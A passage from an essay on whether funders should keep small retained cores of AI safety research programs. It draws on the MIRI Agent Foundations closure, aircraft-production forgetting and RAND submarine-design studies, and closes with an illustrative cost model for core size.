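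Demski's position improved in 2025. His *Understanding Trust project update* of January 2026 reports that grants and donations had paid for his research in 2025 and would do so in 2026. He had supervised four people through a research camp, two of whom became co-authors of a paper on trust between intelligent systems. He had also published a second paper that dropped one of the first paper's simplifying assumptions. He based most of his hope for the next stage on a theory of concepts by Sam Eisenstat, who had also worked on agent foundations at MIRI. Researchers were still producing results on the agenda 18 months after the closure, but as individuals with separate funding.

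In 2026 AFFINE, a training effort in the same tradition, held a month-long seminar in the Czech Republic for 30 participants, with Demski among the mentors. Its organizers then applied for a grant that would pay them minimum wage for two months while they prepared a second seminar for January and worked on a longer fellowship. A program on this budget can pass on ideas but can't employ the people it trains. The organizers hope eventually to build a hub and support several research organizations.

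The group joined Resolution about two years after it left MIRI. Jeremy Gillen, also a former MIRI researcher, announced in *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* that he would join Demski, Eisenstat, Scott Garrabrant and Kaarel Hänni there. Garrabrant was the only member named in MIRI's announcement of the closure. The new team plans to continue in the spirit of the old one, hire more experienced researchers soon and take on junior researchers later. Its projects include the theory of concepts, trust between agents and the foundations of game theory.

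The restart appears to have succeeded, but it isn't a clean test of what happens when all support stops, because other donors paid at least one researcher through the gap and funded part of the work of a retained core. It also depended on a new, very well-funded organization with an interest in theory, which nobody could have counted on in June 2024.

Some of the loss is easy to estimate. If five researchers each lost six months to uncertainty and fundraising, they would lose two and a half years of work in total, worth $750,000 at $300,000 a year. This example is loosely based on Demski's account. It leaves out what the five might have discovered together in two years and the younger researchers they might have trained, either of which could easily be worth more.

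### Was closing the team a mistake?

The commenter who was helping the team at first thought the closure was "a really bad move" and drafted an open letter against it, arguing that the research might be critical and should be ready for a period when AI systems could assist with it. After talking to the researchers, the commenter decided not to publish the letter. With their own organization, the researchers could raise money independently and set their own agenda, which seemed healthier than staying with a host that had little hope for their work.

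Another reader saw an advantage for both sides. MIRI could take more controversial political positions without tying them to the research, and the researchers could approach funders who disagreed with MIRI's politics.

A third commenter found the decision hard to reconcile with MIRI's strategy. Halting AI development is useful because it gives people more time to solve problems, the commenter argued, so MIRI should want somebody to be working on those problems. A member of MIRI replied that its leadership "didn't have enough aggregate hope" in Agent Foundations to keep supporting it, though the member considered the team's existence a net benefit. MIRI still sponsored some alignment research and was open to sponsoring more.

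Later events support part of each view. AI assistance arrived within about two years. According to AFFINE, Demski found that Claude 4.8 had crossed "some sort of tipping point" and let him keep making progress, and the new team joined Resolution partly to try to speed up research with AI. This is close to what the unpublished letter anticipated. However, Gillen isn't sure how much AI will help and expects the work to be of little use if superintelligence comes soon. He also generally gives higher priority to delaying or stopping the race than to technical safety research. MIRI's leaders could therefore have been right about the research's chances of success even though somebody later wanted to restart it.

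The commenter's second thoughts also apply to a retained core, which may have to defend its existence every year if the organization no longer believes in its work. Demski's account shows how much research time that can take. For a theory group, one or two years of guaranteed funding that it can take elsewhere may preserve more than staying at a reluctant organization.

### Two other closures

OpenAI's Superalignment team lasted less than a year. The company announced it in July 2023, promising it a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by then, and gave it four years to solve the problem of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, when its two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left. Leike wrote on leaving that the team had struggled to get the computing power it needed. Fortune (2024) reported his complaint that safety had "taken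 a backseat to shiny products". By August, several other safety researchers had left, including Jan Hendrik Kirchner, Collin Burns and Jeffrey Wu.

The team's best-known research continued at a competitor. In December 2023, the team had published experiments that trained a strong model using only a weaker model's judgments. Leike and Kirchner moved to Anthropic, where Claude agents worked on the same problem in the 2026 study by Wen and colleagues. OpenAI did not rebuild the team in its old form. The *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) found no named successor and no public alignment agenda at the company, although OpenAI still had people working on safety. The departing researchers could take their ideas, but not OpenAI's unreleased models or the computing power it had promised them. They could continue quickly because Anthropic had its own unreleased models and computing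 power.

Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute declined slowly before it closed. Nick Bostrom founded it in 2005 to study large questions about humanity's prospects, including the risks from advanced AI. The institute's closing statement described growing administrative difficulties with the university's Faculty of Philosophy, which froze its fundraising and hiring in 2020. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts, and the institute closed on April 16, 2024. Some of its capacity had already moved elsewhere. Its AI governance group, for instance, became a separate nonprofit, the Centre for the Governance of AI, in 2021.

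The institute's people and papers have remained useful. Toby Ord, a former member, still writes about AI timelines, and Cotton-Barratt's work there on logarithmic returns is still a main source for the argument for gradual reweighting. But the institute had also given people from different fields a place to spend years on questions few university departments would support, and its alumni now work in many separate organizations. The hiring freeze shows that a retained core will shrink if it can't replace people who leave, even without dismissals.

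Neither of these closures resulted from a change in timeline forecasts, so they are evidence about what happens after a program closes, not about when to close one. All three groups were unusually prominent, and their members left while AI safety was expanding. A little-known team that broke up while funding was falling might lose most of its people to other fields, and probably nobody would write about it.

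### Forgetting in aircraft production

Economists have measured how quickly organizations forget in industries that make the same product repeatedly. C. Lanier Benkard's *Learning and Forgetting* (2000) used records of the labor Lockheed needed to build its L-1011 TriStar airliner. Lockheed built 250 of them between about 1970 and 1984. Under the usual theory of learning by doing, each aircraft should take less labor than the one before. Lockheed's labor requirements fell at first but rose again after it cut production in the mid-1970s.

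Benkard explained this by letting experience wear away. If E is the stock of experience at the start of a month and q is the number of aircraft built during it, the stock a month later is

E′ = δE + q,

where δ (delta) is the share of old experience that survives the month. Ordinary learning models set δ to 1, so the firm never forgets. Benkard's estimates imply that only about 61% of the stock survives a full year. Workers leave or change jobs, and when a factory cuts production, layoffs and reassignments can put people into tasks they haven't done before. Experience also carried over only partly from one version of the aircraft to the next.

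The next table applies this rate to a hypothetical program that stopped completely. It assumes that each doubling of experience cuts the labor needed by 20%, which is a traditional rule of thumb for aircraft and not Benkard's own estimate.

| Years closed | Experience left | Extra labor for the first unit after reopening |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | 17% |
| 2 | 37% | 37% |
| 3 | 23% | 61% |
| 5 | 8% | 122% |

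The program could still work after losing most of its experience, but it would be slower and more expensive. A funder could accept 37% more labor for a short time if the closure had saved two years of running costs.

Under the same equation, if a small core does 15% of the program's normal work for two years, the stock of experience falls to 47% of its old level, compared with 37% under complete closure. The benefit is modest because experience in this model comes only from the volume of production. A core can do much better if it keeps the most skilled people and they can teach others, but the equation doesn't represent this.

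These figures come from one product at one company, and Benkard inferred the stock of experience from labor records because nobody can observe it directly. The 61% comes from a factory that kept working, so applying it to a complete shutdown is a guess. Other influences on labor, such as the introduction of a shorter TriStar, also make the estimate less certain.

Research involves much less repetition than building aircraft. The most similar work in AI safety is running a standard set of evaluations and teaching one group of students after another. Even these tasks change with each generation of AI models, so a program that stays open also loses some of the value of its experience. Only the additional loss from closing is a reason to stay open.

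### Tacit knowledge in weapons design

Tacit knowledge is what people know how to do but have not put into words, and perhaps couldn't, so it is hard to store in documents. An example is a designer's sense of when to distrust a calculation. Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi studied an extreme case in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), interviewing weapons designers and examining the history of several countries' programs.

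Countries that built nuclear weapons later did not find it much easier than the first, which suggests that written knowledge is not enough. The United States set up its Los Alamos laboratory in 1943 and tested a bomb in 1945. The Soviet Union had a detailed description of the American design from its spies but still needed four years after the war. Britain had sent scientists to Los Alamos, yet it needed more than five years to go from deciding to build a bomb, in January 1947, to testing one, in October 1952.

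The designers also relied on judgment in using their computer programs, which only approximated what happens in an explosion. They developed this judgment by working with experienced colleagues and comparing their predictions with test results. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if design work stopped and no new generation learned from the old one, nuclear weapons would in an important but qualified sense be "uninvented". A later weapons program would have to reinvent part of the skill, even if it had all the documents. They added that a ban on testing could cause some of the same loss even while the laboratories stayed open.

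This evidence is historical, so it gives no yearly rate of decay. The later programs also had to build factories and obtain uranium or plutonium, often with less money than the Americans had, so their timings don't isolate the effect of tacit knowledge. Designers who value their craft may overstate how hard it would be to replace. Knowing that a bomb is possible and having far better computers would also make reinvention easier than the original invention.

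Agent foundations is similar. It has a good written record, including a 2017 research agenda and a series of well-known results, but the organizers of the AFFINE seminar still found it difficult to steer even very able participants towards the kind of thinking they wanted. Participants learned mostly by explaining ideas to one another, often at a whiteboard, and the organizers want to schedule fewer talks to leave more time for this. Participants rated the seminar highly, but the ratings measure satisfaction a month later, not research skill.

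Secrecy makes the written record less useful. Demski did research at MIRI that was not for publication, and came to think that secrecy slowed the work by cutting off outside feedback. Unpublished work is also more vulnerable when a program closes, because outsiders can't continue it once the people who understand it leave. A program that expects to close should therefore decide what it can publish while its researchers are still there to explain the work.

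### What decays first

The table lists these assets roughly by how soon a closed program would lose much of their value. The times are judgments based on the cases above, not measurements.

| Asset | Time until much of it is gone | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Access to private models and promised computing power | Days to weeks | It belongs to the host or depends on its permission |
| A team that works well together | Weeks to months | Members need other jobs or grants |
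| Skill from repeated practice | One to three years | People forget, leave or change tasks |
| Unwritten judgment | Several years, if its holders do related work | It disappears when they leave the field or retire |
| Test software | One to three years | New models make the old tests too easy |
| Papers and mathematical results | Decades | Anyone can read them |

How much expertise survives a program's closure depends on what its staff do next. Researchers who stay in the field keep their unwritten judgment and may form a team again, as the MIRI group did. If they leave for good, their papers may be all that remains. Two programs of the same size can therefore have very different restart costs, depending on whether their staff can do similar work elsewhere.

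Under the keep-or-close rule, a core is therefore worth more for protecting an agreement with an AI developer, which would lapse if nobody maintained it, than for preserving published papers. For theory, bridging grants may be cheaper than a core. Six-month grants of $150,000 each would cost $750,000 for five researchers, who could do research while they looked for longer-term support.

The $20 million funder's training program is harder to preserve in this way. Its past graduates would keep their skills if they found research jobs, and its teaching materials would still be usable with some updating. But its mentors would take on other commitments within months, and applicants would go to other programs. If several similar programs were still running, the funder could later send students to them. But if it had closed the only one of its kind, to restart it the funder would have to persuade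 new mentors that the program would last longer this time.

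## How small the retained core can be

A retained core can probably be very small, though it needs working software, access to models and a source of money as well as staff. A program that would employ 20 people at full size might need to keep only three. These numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured how small a core can be in AI safety. The closest worked example is a study of submarine designers.

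### Designers without a submarine

In the mid-2000s, the US Navy was finishing the design of its Virginia-class attack submarines. For the first time since it began building nuclear submarines, it had no new design to start next. It asked RAND, a research organization, how many designers and engineers its two submarine shipyards should keep during the gap. Schank, Arena and colleagues (2007), in *Sustaining the Ability to Design Nuclear Submarines*, concluded that keeping more people than the remaining work required would cost less than letting the workforce shrink and rebuilding it later.

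RAND assumed that the next submarine design would start in 2014, take 15 years and need 35 million hours of work, like the Virginia class. It then simulated the workforce at each shipyard in three-month steps. In the simulation, people retire or leave, newcomers work slowly until they gain experience, and the shipyard can hire only as fast as it can absorb new staff. If the work falls behind, the design takes longer, and each 1% of delay adds 1% to its cost. That ratio fits the Ohio and Virginia classes, but the Seawolf class ran 107% over schedule and 212% over cost. RAND repeated the simulation for many core sizes and looked for the one with the lowest total labor cost.

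| | Electric Boat | Newport News |
|---|---|---|
| Delay to the next design with no extra staff | 3 years | 7 years |
| Cheapest workforce to keep | 800 | 1,050 |
| Cost of filling the gap with that workforce | $0.6 billion | $0.9 billion |
| Gap and next design together | $3.5 billion | $3.7 billion |
| Next design with no extra staff in the gap | $3.9 billion | $5.8 billion |
| Saving | 10% | 36% |

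These cores are large. A core of 800 is two-thirds of the average staff of about 1,200 that the design would occupy for 15 years. However, Schank and colleagues point out that the figures include people the shipyards needed for other work. At Electric Boat, that work would never employ fewer than about 400.

The best core size barely changed when RAND moved the start date between 2009 and 2018, but each extra year of waiting cost about $100 million at Electric Boat. Changing the assumptions about hiring, productivity and turnover had a larger effect, giving cores of 650 to 1,000 people there. These results call for some caution because the shipyards supplied most of the information and would have received the money, although RAND compared their figures with those of other shipyards.

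RAND preferred instead to start the next design in 2009 and spread it over 20 years, so that the work itself would keep the designers in practice. Filling the gap would cost only $50 million at Electric Boat and $15 million at Newport News, and the total cost would be 17% and 22% lower, respectively, than with the best 15-year plan. The risks were five more years of overhead, more chances for the Navy to change its requirements, and technology that might be out of date by the time the submarine went to sea.

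An AI safety funder could also support some theoretical research with a smaller team over a longer period. Five theorists working for ten years put in as many hours as ten working for five years, and the funder never has to rebuild the team. But the results arrive later, so this plan suits only scenarios likely to leave ten years for the work.

Britain had received similar advice two years earlier. *The United Kingdom's Nuclear Submarine Industrial Base, Volume 1* (Schank, Riposo and colleagues, 2005) recommended that the Ministry of Defence keep a core of designers, engineers and draughtsmen when demand was low. RAND estimated that this core would need about 200 people, compared with about 750 at the peak of a new design, and would cost roughly £15 million a year. It based the estimate on interviews and records of past programs, not on a simulation. The core could be this small because RAND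 wanted most of the other designers to work on surface ships between submarine projects and then return, though it warned that some might not.

### What happened afterwards

Demand for designers returned about when RAND had forecast. RAND had assumed that the Navy would order the first of its new ballistic-missile submarines in 2022, and the Navy began paying for the first Columbia-class boat in fiscal year 2021. This doesn't show that 800 was the right size for the core, because nobody can observe how the design would have gone with a smaller one.

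Britain's Astute class shows the effects of a gap more clearly. About 16 years separated the first Vanguard-class submarine from the first Astute. In a 2011 review, RAND found that design and construction skills had declined in between, which made the Astute program slower and more expensive. The ministry's mistake was failing to anticipate these effects and budget for rebuilding, though RAND did not conclude that it should have avoided the gap. Trouble with design software and an inexperienced main contractor also contributed, so the gap explains only part of the extra cost. Since the gap came before the 2005 advice, it can't show whether a core of 200 would have worked.

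The US Navy now faces another gap in submarine design work. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Navy Next-Generation Attack Submarine (SSN[X]) Program* (2025), the Navy has postponed buying its next class of attack submarine from 2035 to 2040, and calls the longer wait after the Columbia design "a significant challenge" for the submarine design industry. Even when demand is nearly certain to return, it can return five years late, and the funder of a retained core has to pay for the extra years.

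### What carries over to AI safety

The greatest difference is that the Navy could expect to need submarine designers again, because old submarines wear out, whereas a timeline scenario may never occur. In its US study, RAND tried different start dates for the next design but never considered that there might not be one.

By RAND's figures, keeping a core at Electric Boat through the gap cost $0.6 billion and reduced the cost of the next design from $3.9 billion to $2.9 billion, so it was worthwhile only if the chance of needing that design was above 60%. At Newport News, spending $0.9 billion saved $3 billion, so the chance had to be above only 30%. With the same costs and savings, a funder who saw a 25% chance that transformative AI would arrive late would reject both cores, although a smaller one might still be worthwhile.

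AI safety groups have an advantage in how quickly they can grow. RAND also built a simpler model of a program that needs 100 people at its peak and can grow its workforce by at most 25% a year. Keeping 50 people through the gap caused no measurable delay, but keeping 25 made the next project take 20% longer, and keeping 10 made it take 70% longer. When RAND let the workforce grow by more than 50% a year, however, the size of the core made little difference to the schedule. BlueDot more than tripled its staff in six months, so at least some AI safety organizations can grow much faster than a shipyard. A small core is most plausible where newcomers learn quickly.

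Electric Boat listed 639 technical skills needed for submarine design, and nearly 40% of them took at least five years of experience to develop. RAND recommended focusing on keeping people whose skills take a long time to learn or are used only on submarines. For an AI safety program, this means choosing to keep the person who knows why earlier experiments failed over a good programmer, whom the funder could replace from outside the field.

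RAND also wanted a mix of ages, so that the core would not retire before the next design began. In AI safety, people are more likely to leave for a better-paid job than to retire. Suppose each member has a 20% chance of leaving in any year and the core can't replace them. After two years, a one-person core has a 36% chance of being empty, and a three-person core about 5%.

Sharing a core is cheaper than keeping two. Splitting the next submarine design evenly between the shipyards would have cost 9% more than giving it all to Electric Boat, and 37% more if the split increased the work by a quarter. Countries can also lend each other designers, but only if their gaps in design work come at different times, and in 2005 Britain and the United States were both running out of work. AI safety funders could easily face the same problem, because evidence against a late arrival reaches all of them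 at once. If several funders cut their theory programs in the same month, each may assume that another is keeping a core.

### The parts of a core

RAND focused mainly on people because a shipyard can easily close and reopen its design offices. An AI safety program can lose more than its people. The following list of what a core should contain is a judgment based on what closed programs have lost, not the result of a study.

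- A few people with unwritten knowledge can judge new results and teach newcomers, and they remember which approaches failed.
- Code and data that still run save a new team months of rebuilding and let it compare its results with earlier ones.
- Model and computing access, usually the first thing a closed program loses, lets the program start experiments at once.
- A legal entity and a funding line let the program sign contracts and hire people as soon as the funder decides to expand. A fiscal sponsor can provide the first of these cheaply.
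- A written agenda gives new researchers, or AI agents, a set of open problems and a record of failed attempts.
- A way to recruit, such as regular contact with former staff and a small yearly intake, keeps the program known to the people it would need.

Different programs need these parts in different proportions. The core sizes in the table are also judgments.

| Program | Keep first | Can mostly lapse | Possible core |
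|---|---|---|---|
| Theory group | People who understand one another's work, and the agenda | Computing power, separate administration | 2–3 theorists |
| Program that trains models | Code, data, access and the engineers who have used them | Large training runs | 3–4 engineers and a small computing budget |
| Policy team | Contacts with officials and knowledge of current proposals | Long research projects | 1–2 people |

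A theory group needs at least two people, so that they can check each other's arguments. The group can work without an organization of its own, as the Agent Foundations researchers did after they left MIRI. A university or a larger research group could host it.

Software for a program that trains models is more fragile, because code that worked two years ago may fail on new chips or with new versions of the tools it depends on. AI agents can do much of the repair work, but an engineer who has watched many training runs is more likely to notice a problem in a run that looks normal. Computing power could easily cost more than the engineers, so the core should buy only enough for small runs and try to negotiate the right to buy more at short notice.

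A policy team can preserve little of its usefulness in documents, because officials change jobs, elections replace ministers, and a briefing on last year's bill soon loses its value. Retaining one person who keeps meeting officials may preserve more than a complete archive would. The team should also keep its draft proposals up to date, because a government may want one within weeks of an incident.

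### Useful work in the meantime

Core staff can do other work during the gap. RAND considered several options for submarine designers, including improving the existing class, designing submarines that nobody would build, working on surface ships and helping an ally. Each would use only some of their skills. Upgrades rarely change the basic shape of the hull. A study of a new concept employs only 25 to 50 people, who never learn from mistakes made in construction. Neither upgrades nor concept studies give designers full practice in fitting a whole submarine together.

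Too much of this other work can also erode the skills the core is meant to preserve. Both shipyards believed that designers who spent more than a year supporting existing submarines began to lose their proficiency in designing new ones.

A theorist from the core could examine the assumptions behind another group's evaluations. Engineers could fine-tune models for other researchers, and policy staff could work on laws that matter regardless of when transformative AI arrives. This other work makes the core cheaper and its jobs more attractive. But its members need regular time for the original program, perhaps one or two days a week, or the program may lapse even though the funder still employs them.

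### A sizing example

Suppose a research program employs 20 people at full size, at $300,000 each per year. The funder is choosing between no core, a core of three and a core of eight. All of the numbers in this example are invented:

- Any core costs another $300,000 a year for software, model access, computing power and administration.
- During a restart, each person can train one newcomer every six months, so the staff doubles in that time.
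- With no core, the funder first needs eight months and $2 million to find three people and rebuild everything else.
- Recruiting and training cost $50,000 per new person.
- Until the program is back at full size, each missing person costs $25,000 a month in lost value, after subtracting the salary that the funder saves.

A core of n people then takes 6 × log₂(20/n) months to reach full size. The loss at a restart is the sum of the rebuilding cost, the recruitment cost and the value of the missing work.

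| Core | Yearly cost ($ million) | Months to full size | Loss at a restart ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 24 | 11.5 |
| 3 people | 1.2 | 16 | 5.4 |
| 8 people | 2.7 | 8 | 2.0 |

To compare the cores, the funder multiplies each core's loss by the chance of needing the program in a given year, then adds that core's yearly cost. As in the earlier rule capping spending on a core, this chance is usually much lower than the probability of the scenario.

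| Yearly chance of needing the program | No core ($ million) | 3 people ($ million) | 8 people ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6 | 1.5 | 2.8 |
| 15% | 1.7 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| 30% | 3.5 | 2.8 | 3.3 |
| 50% | 5.8 | 3.9 | 3.7 |

Keeping no core is cheapest when the chance of reopening the program is below about 20% a year. A core of three people is best between 20% and 44%, and a core of eight is best above that. At 44% a year, the funder would expect to reopen the program in two or three years, so a core of eight mainly makes sense when the gap is expected to be short.

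The first three people are worth more than the next five because keeping them saves the funder the eight-month search and the $2 million of rebuilding, while the next five only make the program grow faster. If the staff could double every three months instead of six, a core of eight would be best only when the chance was above 82%, but the threshold for three people would stay at about 20%. This agrees with RAND's finding that the size of the core matters less when a workforce can grow quickly.

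A larger core is easier to justify if its members also do other work. If they spent half their time on projects worth half their salaries, and this didn't slow the restart, keeping three people would be justified at a yearly chance above 12%, and keeping eight at a chance above 22%.

### Testing whether the core still works

A core can decay without anyone noticing, because nobody relies on it from day to day. The funder can check by asking the core's staff to carry out a small restart each year. In a program that trains models, someone who didn't write the code should set it up on a new machine from the written instructions, train a small model and compare the result with last year's. If only the original author can make the code run, the program will struggle to restart after that person leaves.

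Training a newcomer each year is a good test of the people and the agenda. The core could take on one person for three months and give them a real problem. In a theory group, the newcomer might first look for the error in an old proof that the group knows to be wrong. If no suitable person applies, or the newcomer can't make sense of the agenda, the funder learns something that a progress report would probably have left out. The program could also hire a successful newcomer during a restart.

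Access, money and recruitment need only brief checks. Every few months, the core can run a small experiment through each private connection it has to a developer's models. Once a year, it can ask the funder to confirm in writing how much it would release and how soon, and ask ten former colleagues whether they would return within three months. A policy team can send a draft proposal to officials and see how many reply.

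Each part of the core may work when tested alone and still fail to work with the others, as submarine designers can practice their separate specialties without completing a submarine. An evaluation core should therefore sometimes produce a finished report on a public model within a month. The $20 million funder's training program could have two organizers who run one small course a year. If mentors stopped volunteering or graduates couldn't find research jobs, the funder would know before it tried to reopen the full program.

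Someone outside the core should judge the tests, and a failure should have consequences. If the core of three in the sizing example had only an even chance of working when needed, the yearly chance of needing the program would have to exceed 39%, instead of 20%, to justify the cost. After a failed test, the funder could give the core three months to fix the problem, and close the core if it fails again.
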